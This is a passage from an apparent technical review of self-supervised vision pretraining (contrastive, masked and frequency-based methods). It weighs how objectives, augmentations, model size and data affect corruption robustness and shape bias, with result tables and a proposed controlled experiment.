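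View matching directly trains the model to be robust to these distortions. Suppose MoCo v3 receives a sharp crop and a blurred crop of the cat, and the blur lowers the similarity of their vectors from 1 to 0.8. With 4,095 negatives at right angles to the first vector and a temperature of 0.2, the loss rises from about 3.4 to 4.3. Training lowers the loss by making the features less sensitive to blur. Random contrast changes likewise make the features less sensitive to contrast.

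Training on blurred images might also help a model handle noise, although neither recipe adds noise. A model can learn to ignore blur by ignoring fine detail, which is also what high-frequency noise mostly alters. So even if the contrastive model does better on noisy images, that doesn't show that the contrastive loss itself favors low frequencies.

### Augmentation and objective varied separately

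Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of the objective on shape bias from the effect of augmentation. They trained ResNet-50s with several objectives, and gave one of the supervised networks the same augmentations as SimCLR (random crops, color distortion and blur). They then froze the convolutional layers, retrained the remaining layers on ImageNet labels, and tested the networks on the style-transfer images from Geirhos and colleagues.

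| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary augmentations | 13.5 | 48.2 | 0.219 |
| Supervised, SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1 | 34.0 | 0.404 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 0.370 |
| Exemplar | 7.5 | 44.7 | 0.144 |

SimCLR's shape bias is 0.151 higher than that of the ordinary supervised network. Giving the supervised network SimCLR's augmentations raises its shape bias by 0.185, and replacing the supervised loss with the contrastive loss then lowers it by 0.034. Hermann and colleagues conclude that augmentation mattered more than the objective.

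Some of the 0.185 difference may come from longer training, because the second supervised network used SimCLR's training setup, which runs for 1,000 epochs. In another experiment, extending supervised training from 90 to 270 epochs raised shape bias from 0.552 to 0.622.

Exemplar is an older view-matching method. It alters copies of each image with random crops and frequent conversion to grayscale, then trains a network to represent copies of the same image more similarly than copies of different images. The resulting network has a lower shape bias than the ordinary supervised network, so matching views doesn't reliably produce a shape bias.

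Hermann and colleagues also measured the effect of single augmentations on a supervised ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 0.195. Blur raised the shape bias to 0.252, color distortion to 0.258 and Gaussian noise to 0.307. Combining all three with larger crops, stronger distortion and longer training raised it to 0.622. Accuracy on intact photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Random cropping had the opposite effect. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.195 when trained on random crops, compared with 0.284 when trained on central crops. Hermann and colleagues had predicted this because a random crop can cut off much of an object's outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue than texture.

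The same argument applies to view matching, perhaps more strongly. If one crop shows the cat's ear and the other shows its back, the crops share fur but no outline, so fur is the more reliable cue for matching them. Cropping should therefore push a contrastive network toward texture, while blur and color distortion should push it toward shape. If so, the shape bias that Park and colleagues found in MoCo v3 may come more from blur and color distortion than from the task of matching crops.

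The closest equivalent for robustness is *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, in which Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) added the contrastive loss and augmentations of an earlier MoCo to a supervised ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 41.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and from 3.4% to 7.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. With similar augmentations but no contrastive loss, the supervised network reached 41.2% and 8.0%, so the augmentations were enough to produce the whole gain on both sets.

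Augmentation alone may also account for nearly all of the gain in their ImageNet-C results. The reported error on corrupted images is 54.3% with the contrastive loss and 68.9% with only the augmentations, but these two figures may not be on the same scale. The same table gives 78.5% for a standard ResNet-50 and 60.8% for their own, although the two are within a point of each other on intact images. The 78.5 looks like an mCE, since it is close to the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for a ResNet-50. If the 68.9 is also an mCE, it corresponds to an error of about 55%, close to the 54.3% with the loss.

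### Changing the augmentations of MAE

MAE's response to different augmentations is known only in part. He and colleagues pretrained a ViT-L with four sets of augmentations and measured its accuracy on intact photographs:

| Augmentation | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 65.7 |
| Crops of fixed size | 84.7 | 73.1 |
| Crops of random size | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Random crops and color jittering | 84.3 | 71.9 |

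He and colleagues left color jittering out of their standard recipe because it slightly lowered accuracy. Its effect on shape bias or on accuracy with low-contrast images could be quite different, but they didn't measure either.

Even identical augmentations would affect MAE and MoCo v3 differently. In MAE, color jittering changes both the visible patches and the hidden patches that the network must predict. If jittering halves the contrast of the cat photograph, the correct prediction has half the contrast too. The encoder therefore has to keep information about contrast, whereas discarding it helps MoCo v3.

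The version of MAE that predicts normalized pixels is a partial exception. Normalization removes changes of contrast from the target, so this version could learn to ignore them, somewhat as MoCo v3 does. He and colleagues tested color jittering with unnormalized pixels, so their result doesn't show whether it does.

View matching works less well when cropping is the only distortion. He and colleagues cite earlier results in which this reduced accuracy by 13% for BYOL and 28% for SimCLR. Two crops of the cat photograph usually share its orange and gray, so the network can probably match them by color without learning much else. A contrastive ViT trained only on crops might therefore do badly on corrupted images because it does badly on all images.

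### Probing, recipes and model size

The disadvantage of masked networks under linear probing shrinks as the networks get larger. MoCo v3 leads MAE by 8.7 points with a ViT-B (76.7% against 68.0%), but by only 1.8 with a ViT-L and 1.5 with the even larger ViT-H. When He and colleagues also trained the last four blocks of each ViT-L, MAE was 2.6 points ahead.

Unequal clean accuracy also makes Islam and colleagues' results harder to interpret, as it did for DINO and MAE on CIFAR-100. Under linear probing, their purely contrastive ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy about ten points below that of the supervised one. On ImageNet-C it loses fewer points (34.9 against 37.4) but a larger share of its accuracy (53% against 49%).

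Fine-tuning brings clean accuracies closer together, but it also adds augmentations. MAE's fine-tuning recipe includes RandAug, which randomly distorts the training images. MAE has therefore trained on distorted photographs before it is tested on ImageNet-C, though for far fewer epochs than MoCo v3 or DINO, so fine-tuning reduces the difference in augmentation but doesn't remove it.

Training recipes can change mCE by almost two thirds as much as the objective seems to. A ViT-B that He and colleagues trained from scratch on labels had an mCE of 45.8. DeiT, which has the same objective and nearly the same design, had an mCE of 49.7 in Bachmann and colleagues' comparison. The two networks differ by only half a point in accuracy on intact images, but by 3.9 in mCE. DINO and MAE differed by 6.1 in mCE in Bachmann and colleagues' comparison.

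Model size matters even more. He and colleagues tested MAE and supervised ViTs of three sizes:

| Network | Measure | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Intact images (%) | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Supervised | Intact images (%) | 82.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| MAE | mCE (lower is better) | 51.7 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| Supervised | mCE (lower is better) | 45.8 | 42.3 | 41.3 |

MAE is clearly less robust than the supervised network at the smallest size, about equal at the middle size and clearly more robust at the largest. Between ViT-B and ViT-H, its error on intact images falls by a fifth and its mCE by a third. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. (The ViT-H also uses slightly smaller patches, 14 pixels wide.)

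If MAE's high mCE came from its objective alone, the objective's effect would have to depend strongly on model size. The table includes no view-matching networks, so it can't rule out that DINO or MoCo v3 would improve just as much with size and stay ahead of MAE. But their advantage at ViT-B is weak evidence about larger models.

Higher clean accuracy can also come with lower robustness. When He and colleagues enlarged the ViT-H's input from 224 to 448 pixels, accuracy on clean images rose to 87.8%, but mCE worsened from 33.8 to 36.8.

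### Training data

Training images can matter more than the loss, at least for robustness to natural changes. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used a measure that allows for clean accuracy. From the results of many ordinary ImageNet classifiers, they fit a function $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a changed test set from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

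$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

For example, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the test set, so a classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNet-V2. CLIP models lose only about 6 points. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNet-V2, which is 6 points above the expected 63%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points.

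Fang and colleagues tested models pretrained on ImageNet with three view-matching methods, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. They tested the models under distribution shift, using ImageNet-V2, sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints. All three models had little or no effective robustness, although their augmentations and training methods differed considerably.

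Contrastive pretraining did better with different photographs. Fang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained with SimCLR on about 15 million Flickr images and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, using class names found in the captions as labels. Its effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP network trained on the full set of images and captions. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes much more from the variety of its training images than from the contrastive loss or the captions.

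These results count against the idea that a contrastive loss makes a network robust in general. They are much weaker evidence about noise, blur and contrast, because Fang and colleagues deliberately left out artificial corruptions. A network that has learned to ignore blur could do well on blurred images without any advantage on sketches or new photographs. Fang and colleagues also didn't test any networks trained with masked image modeling.

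Training data can also differ between ImageNet models. BEiT gets its prediction targets from a network pretrained on 250 million images, so it benefits indirectly from far more data than MAE or MoCo v3. CLIP's training images differ even more, so its robustness is weak evidence of how a contrastive loss affects models trained on ImageNet.

### An experiment that would isolate the objective

A controlled test would pretrain MAE and MoCo v3 on the same ImageNet images, with the same ViT-B and ViT-L architectures. It would train each method once with only crops and flips, and once with the full set of MoCo v3 augmentations. A third version of MAE would receive distorted visible patches but predict the undistorted pixels, so that its loss would reward ignoring the distortions, as MoCo v3's does.

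The two methods should also receive similar amounts of computation. Training both for the same number of epochs doesn't ensure this, because in each epoch MAE's encoder processes a quarter of every image, while MoCo v3 processes two full crops. Kaiming He and colleagues needed 31 hours to pretrain a ViT-L for 1,600 epochs with MAE, and 36 hours for 300 epochs with MoCo v3 on the same hardware.

Fine-tuning would have to be identical and use only crops and flips, because RandAug would bring distortions back in. The researcher would then test every network on each of the 15 corruptions at each severity. To allow for clean accuracy, effective robustness could be computed separately for each corruption $c$,

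$$\rho_c(f) = \mathrm{acc}_c(f) - \beta_c\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big),$$

with $\beta_c$ fitted to a common set of reference networks. Comparing checkpoints with equal clean accuracy would be a simpler alternative.

If the contrastive loss itself creates a preference for low frequencies, MoCo v3 should do better on noisy and blurred images even when both networks are trained with only crops and flips. If MoCo v3's augmentations are responsible, its advantage on blurred images should mostly disappear under that training, along with any advantage on images with altered contrast. Adding noise to the same test images one frequency band at a time would show whether the networks' sensitivity to frequency had also changed.

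The results might not divide neatly into a part due to the objective and a part due to augmentation. Here are invented accuracies on blurred images for four networks with equal clean accuracy:

| Network | Crops and flips only (%) | All augmentations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 52 | 60 |
| MAE | 50 | 51 |

MoCo v3's advantage over MAE is 2 points with crops and flips and 9 points with all the augmentations. Blurred training images help MoCo v3 through its loss, so neither figure is the true effect of the objective. If the third version of MAE scored 58%, most of the 9-point advantage would come from training a network to ignore blur, which reconstruction can also do. If it stayed near 51%, matching views would be the more likely cause.

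## Can the frequency bias be changed within one objective?

Comparing MAE with DINO can't isolate the effect of frequency, because the two methods differ in many other ways. A more direct test keeps the method fixed and changes which frequencies its training images or prediction targets contain. If relying on high frequencies makes a network fragile, training that reduces this reliance should make it more robust to noise and blur, though perhaps less robust to lowered contrast. Such interventions change robustness, sometimes by a lot, but not always in the expected direction.

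### Small images first, full-size images later

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, changed the training images of DINOv2, whose loss combines view matching with a masked-patch term. Their recipe has three steps:

1. For the first 75% of the epochs, the program takes DINOv2's usual crops and halves their width and height, from 224 to 112 pixels for large crops and from 96 to 48 for small ones.
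2. It resets the optimizer, so that the network can again learn quickly.
3. For the last 25% of the epochs, it uses full-size crops and puts Gaussian noise on a random square of each image.

A curriculum is a training order that runs from easy to hard examples. Here the small images are the easy ones because they contain only the coarser detail of each photograph.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained ViT-S/16s on ImageNet-100, with 500 training images per class. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on intact images, and tested it on 19 corruptions: the usual 15 plus Gaussian blur, speckle noise, saturation and spatter. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

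| Test images | DINOv2, 250 epochs | Curriculum, 200 epochs | Curriculum and noise patches, 200 epochs | DINOv2, 200 epochs | Noise patches, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 29.6 | 57.5 | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| Defocus blur | 42.0 | 40.2 | 42.3 | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Motion blur | 43.6 | 45.9 | 45.4 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
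| Contrast | 51.5 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Fog | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Average of all 19 | 46.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 | 39.3 | 44.9 |

The curriculum alone hardly changes the average, but it changes which corruptions reduce accuracy the most. At nearly equal clean accuracy, the network gains 3.7 points under lowered contrast and loses 2.5 under Gaussian noise and 2.4 under Gaussian blur.

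Zhang and colleagues call the result a high-frequency bias in their text but a low-frequency bias in a table caption, so the results on individual corruptions are more informative than either label. Yin and colleagues' high-pass ResNet-50 differed from their unfiltered network in the same directions. The curriculum therefore seems to make DINOv2 rely somewhat more on high frequencies, even though three quarters of its training uses images without their finest detail. Motion blur is an exception, since it also removes fine detail but accuracy on it rises by 2.2 points.

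The changes are small, the table has no error bars, and the baseline trained for 50 more epochs. Still, the network did worse on all four kinds of noise and better on brightness, contrast, fog and frost.

### Why small images might not teach a low-frequency bias

Zhang and colleagues suggest that introducing fine detail late in training forces the network to learn features invariant to that detail, and that this makes the network more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions. This explanation is hard to follow, because features invariant to fine detail should make the network less sensitive to noise.

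The way the images are shrunk may offer a simpler explanation. Halving an image removes patterns that repeat more often than every 4 pixels, but it also squeezes the remaining patterns, so a stripe in the cat's fur that repeated every 8 pixels now repeats every 4. The patches are still 16 pixels wide, so the network still receives plenty of detail that is fine compared with a patch. Its input contains less information about the cat but isn't short of high frequencies, measured in cycles per pixel.

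Blurring the crops without shrinking them would remove those frequencies from the input, but it would lose most of the training speedup, because a 224-pixel crop has 196 patches and a 112-pixel crop has only 49. Shrinking made sense for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted faster training as well as robustness, but it is an imperfect test of the frequency explanation.

### What the noise patches change

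The noise patches have a much larger effect. Adding them to ordinary DINOv2 training raises accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7% and slightly raises clean accuracy. The network trained on Gaussian noise, so this gain isn't robustness to an unfamiliar corruption. Shot, impulse and speckle noise are also similar to the noise it trained on.

Blur is more informative because a network can become robust to noise by ignoring high frequencies, and it would then lose little when blur removes them. Yin and colleagues' low-pass ResNet-50 was better on both Gaussian noise and defocus blur. By contrast, the noise patches lower DINOv2's accuracy by 1.8 points under Gaussian blur and 1.1 under defocus blur. DINOv2 has evidently learned to cope with noise without giving up fine detail, perhaps by learning to tell random grain from details such as hair.

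The effect on blur also depends on the rest of the training. When the patches are added to the curriculum, accuracy under Gaussian blur rises by 2.5 points instead of falling. This reversal is hard to describe with a single scale from low-frequency to high-frequency bias.

The full recipe raises average accuracy on corrupted images by 6.0 points compared with DINOv2 at 250 epochs. The four kinds of noise account for 5.2 of those points, and the other 15 corruptions account for 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also tried the full recipe on SimCLR with a ResNet, where accuracy on corrupted images rose from 31.0% to 38.7% and clean accuracy stayed about the same. They don't break that gain down by corruption, so it too may come mainly from noise.

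The robustness gain disappeared in a larger experiment with a ViT-B/16 and all of ImageNet. FastDINOv2 had an average error of 56.7% on corrupted images and an accuracy of 76.2% on clean images, compared with 56.5% and 77.8% for DINOv2. It still cut training time from 16.6 to 10.3 days.

It isn't clear why. The noise patches may matter less when a network is trained on more data, or they may still help with noise while accuracy on other corruptions falls. If accuracy rose by 20 points on the three standard kinds of noise, the other 12 corruptions would have to lose about 5 points each to keep the average unchanged. Separate results for each corruption would settle this, as they did on ImageNet-100.

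### Hiding frequencies instead of patches

The same kind of intervention is possible in a reconstruction task. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* replaces the hidden patches of MAE and SimMIM with hidden frequencies. The method, MFM, takes the Fourier transform of an image and draws a circle of radius 16 around the lowest frequency. Half the time it removes everything outside the circle, and half the time everything inside. It then turns the rest back into an ordinary image, which goes to the network whole. A single linear layer converts the network's output into an image, and the loss compares the missing frequencies with the true ones:

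$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MFM}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(u,v)\in M} \big|\hat{F}(u,v) - F(u,v)\big|^{\gamma},$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden frequencies, and $F$ and $\hat{F}$ are their true and predicted values.

The circle contains only about 800 of the 50,176 frequencies in a 224-pixel image, or 1.6%. A wave at its edge repeats every 14 pixels, slightly less than the width of a patch. If the input keeps only the low frequencies, it shows a blurry orange shape on gray, and the network has to predict the whiskers. The whiskers and outlines remain when the input keeps only the high frequencies, but the network has to predict the colors.

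The exponent $\gamma$ is 1 by default, which weakens the usual advantage of strong, low frequencies. If the network misses a strong wave by 10 and a faint one by 1, the strong wave contributes 100 times as much to a squared loss ($\gamma = 2$), but only 10 times as much with $\gamma = 1$. Fine-tuning accuracy was 83.1% with $\gamma = 1$ and 82.5% with $\gamma = 2$.

Three related tasks damage the whole image and train the network to restore it. Super-resolution shrinks the image by a factor of eight and enlarges it again, deblurring starts from a blurred image, and denoising starts from a noisy one. Here are the results after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. The patch-masking row is MAE for the ViT and SimMIM for the ResNet:

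| Pretraining task | ViT-B, intact (%) | ViT-B, mCE | ResNet-50, intact (%) | ResNet-50, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 81.8 | 48.5 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Patch masking | 82.9 | 52.3 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Deblurring | 81.7 | 49.2 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| Denoising | 82.7 | 47.8 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| MFM | 83.1 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 74.2 |

Among the ViTs, MFM has an mCE 4.8 lower than MAE's, and super-resolution's is 6.0 lower. The second gap is about the same as the gap between DINO and MAE in Bachmann and colleagues' comparison. A network trained to reconstruct pixels or frequencies can thus be much more robust than MAE, so MAE's poor mCE can't be due to reconstruction in general.

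Super-resolution also counts against the idea that predicting fine detail makes a network fragile. The network has to predict missing fine detail, yet super-resolution gives the lowest mCE with both architectures. The input may matter more than the target. Unlike FastDINOv2's small crops, these images are shrunk and then enlarged to full size, so the input lacks high frequencies. The network can't learn to depend on fine detail it never receives in pretraining, although it could learn to during fine-tuning.

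Deblurring fits this explanation less well. It also removes high frequencies from the input, but its mCE with the ViT is slightly worse than that of training on labels alone. The blur may have been too mild, because a Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies gradually and a network could amplify what is left. Clean accuracy also suggests this, since it rose from 79.7% with the weakest blur to 81.7% with a much stronger one.

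Familiarity with the corruptions could instead explain the good results. Super-resolution pretraining uses images similar to the pixelated and blurred ones in ImageNet-C, and denoising uses Gaussian noise. But denoising raised the ResNet's mCE above that of the network trained only on labels, so familiarity alone isn't enough. The study reports only the average over all corruptions, so readers can't check whether each task helps with the type of corruption it repairs.

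The most useful comparison would be between a version of MFM that always hides high frequencies and one that always hides low frequencies. The study trained both, and their accuracies on clean images were nearly identical, at 82.4% and 82.3%, compared with 76.5% for a network that just copied the intact image. The study did not test either version on corrupted images, where a frequency bias should show.

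MFM also differs from MAE in more than its mask. MAE's encoder processes a quarter of the patches, while MFM's processes a complete, filtered image and is not followed by a deep decoder. In a closer comparison, the study kept MFM's setup but hid patches instead of frequencies. Accuracy on intact images fell from 83.1% to 82.8% for the ViT and from 78.5% to 77.7% for the ResNet, but the study again gives no mCE for the ViT in this version.

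*Frequency-Guided Masking for Enhanced Vision Self-Supervised Learning* extends MFM by choosing which frequencies to hide separately for each image. It finds the image's strongest 0.5%, 1% or 5% of frequencies and either removes them or keeps only them. It also adds a DINO-style teacher that processes the unfiltered image, because a network pretrained only on filtered images needs more labeled data to adapt to normal ones. The teacher is a sensible addition for accuracy, but it changes the objective along with the frequencies, so the method is less useful for testing the causal effect of the frequencies alone.

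### Filtering only the target

If MAE is fragile because it has to predict fine texture, removing that texture from the target should help. *PixMIM* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2023) does this with a low-pass filter that keeps about a tenth of the frequencies, so the finest waves left in the target repeat every 5.6 pixels. The encoder still receives sharp image patches, but the target for each hidden patch is slightly blurred.

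The filter changed the reconstructions as intended, making them less accurate at high frequencies and slightly more accurate at low ones. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned MAE and two of its variants, with and without their method, and measured mCE:

| Base method | Original mCE | PixMIM mCE |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 51.7 | 49.9 |
| LSMAE (longer sequences of patches) | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| ConvMAE (adds convolutions) | 45.5 | 45.3 |

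The improvements are all in the expected direction but modest. For MAE, the improvement of 1.8 is less than a third of the gap to DINO that Bachmann and colleagues found. The choice between MAE and ConvMAE has a larger effect than the filter.

PixMIM also uses milder cropping, which raises the share of the object covered by visible patches from 17.1% to 22.1% on average. The mCE results reflect both changes together. Liu and colleagues tested them separately only on intact images, where each helped about equally. Linear probing accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.7% with the filter, to 62.5% with the new crop and to 63.3% with both. The crop could therefore be responsible for a good part of the robustness gain.

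The same uncertainty applies to shape bias, which rose for all three methods. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the filter. But Hermann and colleagues found that random crops lower the shape bias of a ResNet-50 compared with central crops, so showing more of the object could raise shape bias without any filtering.

We should expect a small effect if the input matters more than the target. PixMIM leaves all the fine detail in the visible patches, and that detail can still help the model predict a blurred target. Accuracy was highest with a filter radius of 40 and slightly lower with 30, which suggests that the target should also keep some fine detail. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of object edges.

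*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) filters a copy of the input image instead of a reconstruction target. An extra loss trains a convolutional network to respond the same way to the original image and its low-pass copy. The hypothesis is that features that survive blurring reflect shape more than texture. View matching already does something similar when one view is blurred. The method has the usual difficulty that a crisp outline partly depends on the high frequencies the filter removes.

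### Removing low frequencies

The frequency account also implies that a network that depends on low frequencies should do badly on foggy images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) tests this with ResNet-50s on tasks that mainly require recognizing textures. Even mild fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing low-frequency components from the images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. The study concludes that the networks had learned shortcuts, low-frequency cues that work on ordinary images but fail when fog alters them.

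This is a large effect in the predicted direction, but part of the gain could come from cleaner test images rather than from what the network learned. The main experiment adds fog before filtering the image, so the filter removes much of the fog along with the low frequencies. The result is still consistent with that of FastDINOv2's curriculum, which slightly improved accuracy under fog but made noise more harmful.

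### Denoised images first, noisy images later

In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a curriculum for training when only noisy images are available. They trained a denoising network on the noisy images, without clean examples, and used it to make a denoised copy of the dataset. They trained DINOv2 on the copy for 140 epochs, then reset the training schedule and continued on the noisy originals for 60 epochs. After that, they no longer needed the denoiser.

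They tried the curriculum with six view-matching methods on ImageNet-100, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The accuracies come from linear probing on images with the same noise:

| Method | Architecture | Noisy images throughout (%) | Denoised images first (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | ResNet-50 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 0.9 |
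| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 59.0 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-S | 52.2 | 55.3 | 3.1 |
| DINO | ViT-S | 57.9 | 62.1 | 4.2 |
| iBOT | ViT-S | 56.9 | 62.7 | 5.8 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S | 55.4 | 68.1 | 12.7 |

Every method improved, but DINOv2 gained 14 times as much as SimSiam. Lu and colleagues conclude that the curriculum suits DINOv2 and its relatives best, and that neither a contrastive loss nor a particular architecture is essential. The second conclusion is hard to judge, because the two ResNets gained least and they tested no method with both architectures. MoCo v3 also trained with batches of 128 images instead of its usual 4,096, which made its contrastive task unusually easy.

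Much of DINOv2's gain from the curriculum comes from learning faster. The curriculum's lead shrank from 12.7 points after 200 epochs to 4.3 after 500 and 2.0 after 1,000. On the full ImageNet with the same noise, the lead was only 0.2 points. The curriculum helped more when the noise was strong enough to make many images unrecognizable. With noise that strong, it added 2.5 points on ImageNet, and 4.8 when a frozen copy of the network trained on denoised images also guided the noisy phase.

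The reset also contributes to the gain. Lu and colleagues trained one network on noisy images throughout and restarted its training schedule after 140 epochs. The restart alone improved accuracy about half as much as denoised pretraining without a restart. FastDINOv2 also resets its optimizer between stages, so some of its faster learning may be unrelated to image frequencies.

The noise curriculum is a limited test of frequency bias. Like FastDINOv2, it moves from simpler images to harder ones, but Lu and colleagues mostly tested the networks on the same noise used in training, not on blur or contrast. The curriculum also helped on clean images, where DINOv2 reached 76.7% with it and 74.6% without it after 1,000 epochs. Training on clean images from the start gave 81.4%.

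### Training directly on the distortion

A network can also become robust to noise or blur by training on distorted images. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) start with two copies of a pretrained DINO ViT-B/16. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen and receives a clean image. The other, the student, receives the same image with noise, blur or missing pixels and learns to reproduce the teacher's class token, patch tokens and attention maps. The student is then fine-tuned on labeled distorted images. In most settings, and especially with noise and blur, it was more accurate than a DINO network that had only the fine-tuning.

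Each student trains on one distortion and is tested on that distortion at the same strength. The students trained on noise and those trained on blur start from the same weights and use the same loss, so differences between them must come from the images. Testing each student on the other's distortion would show what kind of robustness it had learned. If training on noise teaches a network to ignore high frequencies, it should also help with blur. But FastDINOv2's noise patches slightly lowered accuracy under Gaussian blur when used alone, which is a reason to doubt that noise training would help with blur.

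## Does combining the objectives help?

Training a network on view matching and masked prediction together usually raises accuracy on intact photographs a little and helps more on tasks such as segmentation. The effect on robustness to noise, blur and lowered contrast is much less certain. The clearest ImageNet-C result comes from a network that combines masking with labels rather than view matching.

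### A weighted sum of the two losses

Park and colleagues built the simplest combination by adding the losses of SimMIM and MoCo v3:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is SimMIM, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is MoCo v3. Networks trained with values in between could beat both on ImageNet, under linear probing as well as after fine-tuning. Park and colleagues plot those results, and they give figures for $\lambda = 0.2$ on two other datasets. One is iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species, and the other is ADE20K:

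| Pretraining | iNaturalist 2018 (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 66.2 | 39.7 |
| Both, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 68.8 | 42.2 |

The combined network beats the better of the other two by about 2.5 points on both datasets, so it does more than average their performance. But its pretraining lasted only 100 epochs, and all three ADE20K scores are far below the 48.1 that MAE reaches after 1,600 epochs. After such short training, the combined network could score higher merely because it learns faster. It also needs more computation per epoch because it evaluates two losses.

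In the combined network, the early layers resemble SimMIM's and the late layers resemble MoCo v3's. Attention depends on the query token in the early layers and is nearly the same for all query tokens in the late ones. The features gain high frequencies in the early layers and lose them in the late ones. Park and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses high-frequency information early and low-frequency information late. But these are frequencies on the token grid, so they don't show that the network uses both texture and shape to recognize objects. Park and colleagues didn't test this network on stylized images, frequency-limited noise or common corruptions.

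### How much does each loss contribute?

A weight of 0.2 doesn't mean that the contrastive loss has a fifth of the influence, because the two losses have different scales. CAN, the method from Mishra and colleagues that adds noise prediction to the other two tasks, is a good example. It takes two distorted views of a photograph, adds noise to both and hides half the patches of each. The encoder processes the visible patches, and the average of its output tokens goes into a contrastive loss. A decoder then handles reconstruction and noise prediction. The total loss is

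$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAN}} = \lambda_{\text{con}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{noise}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}},$$

with weights that add up to 1. The best contrastive weight was only 0.03. But at the end of training the contrastive loss was about 9.1 and the reconstruction loss about 0.16, so the contrastive term contributed about 0.27 to the total and the reconstruction term at most 0.16.

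The size of a loss term also doesn't fully determine its influence, because training follows the gradients, and two large gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Mishra and colleagues therefore checked whether the two tasks interfere with each other. Joint training ended with a slightly lower contrastive loss than contrastive training alone (9.143 against 9.157) and a slightly lower reconstruction loss than reconstruction alone (0.1633 against 0.1658).

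This suggests that the tasks don't conflict much, though the differences are tiny. The reported contrastive losses are probably on a different scale from the formula in the paper, because with CAN's usual batch of 4,096 images, a network that gave every pair the same similarity would have a loss of log 8,191, or about 9.0.

CAN's gain in accuracy depends on the protocol and the baseline. With a ViT-B and 1,600 epochs, it reaches 74.8% under linear probing, above MAE's 68.0% but below MoCo v3's 76.7% and DINO's 78.2%. After fine-tuning, CAN and MAE both reach 83.6%. With a ViT-L and 800 epochs, CAN reaches 84.7% after fine-tuning, a point above the MAE that Mishra and colleagues trained themselves but below the published MAE's 84.9%.

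The augmentations may explain why Mishra and colleagues' own MAE did worse. They write that they follow the original recipe, which uses only crops and flips, but their list of MAE settings also includes color jittering, grayscale conversion and blurring. If the list is right, their CAN, SimCLR and MAE all trained with the same distortions. That would make the comparison an unusually fair test of the objectives, even if it put MAE at some disadvantage.

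### Why random crops get in the way

*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) found that adding an ordinary contrastive loss to MAE helped very little. Their method, CMAE, uses two encoders. The main encoder receives a quarter of the patches, as in MAE, and a decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. The second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's, receives an unmasked view. A contrastive loss trains the main encoder to represent its masked view much as the second encoder represents the unmasked one.

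After 300 epochs of pretraining and then fine-tuning, the ImageNet accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| MAE | 82.9 |
| With a contrastive loss | 83.1 |
| With aligned views as well | 83.6 |
| With a feature decoder as well | 83.8 |

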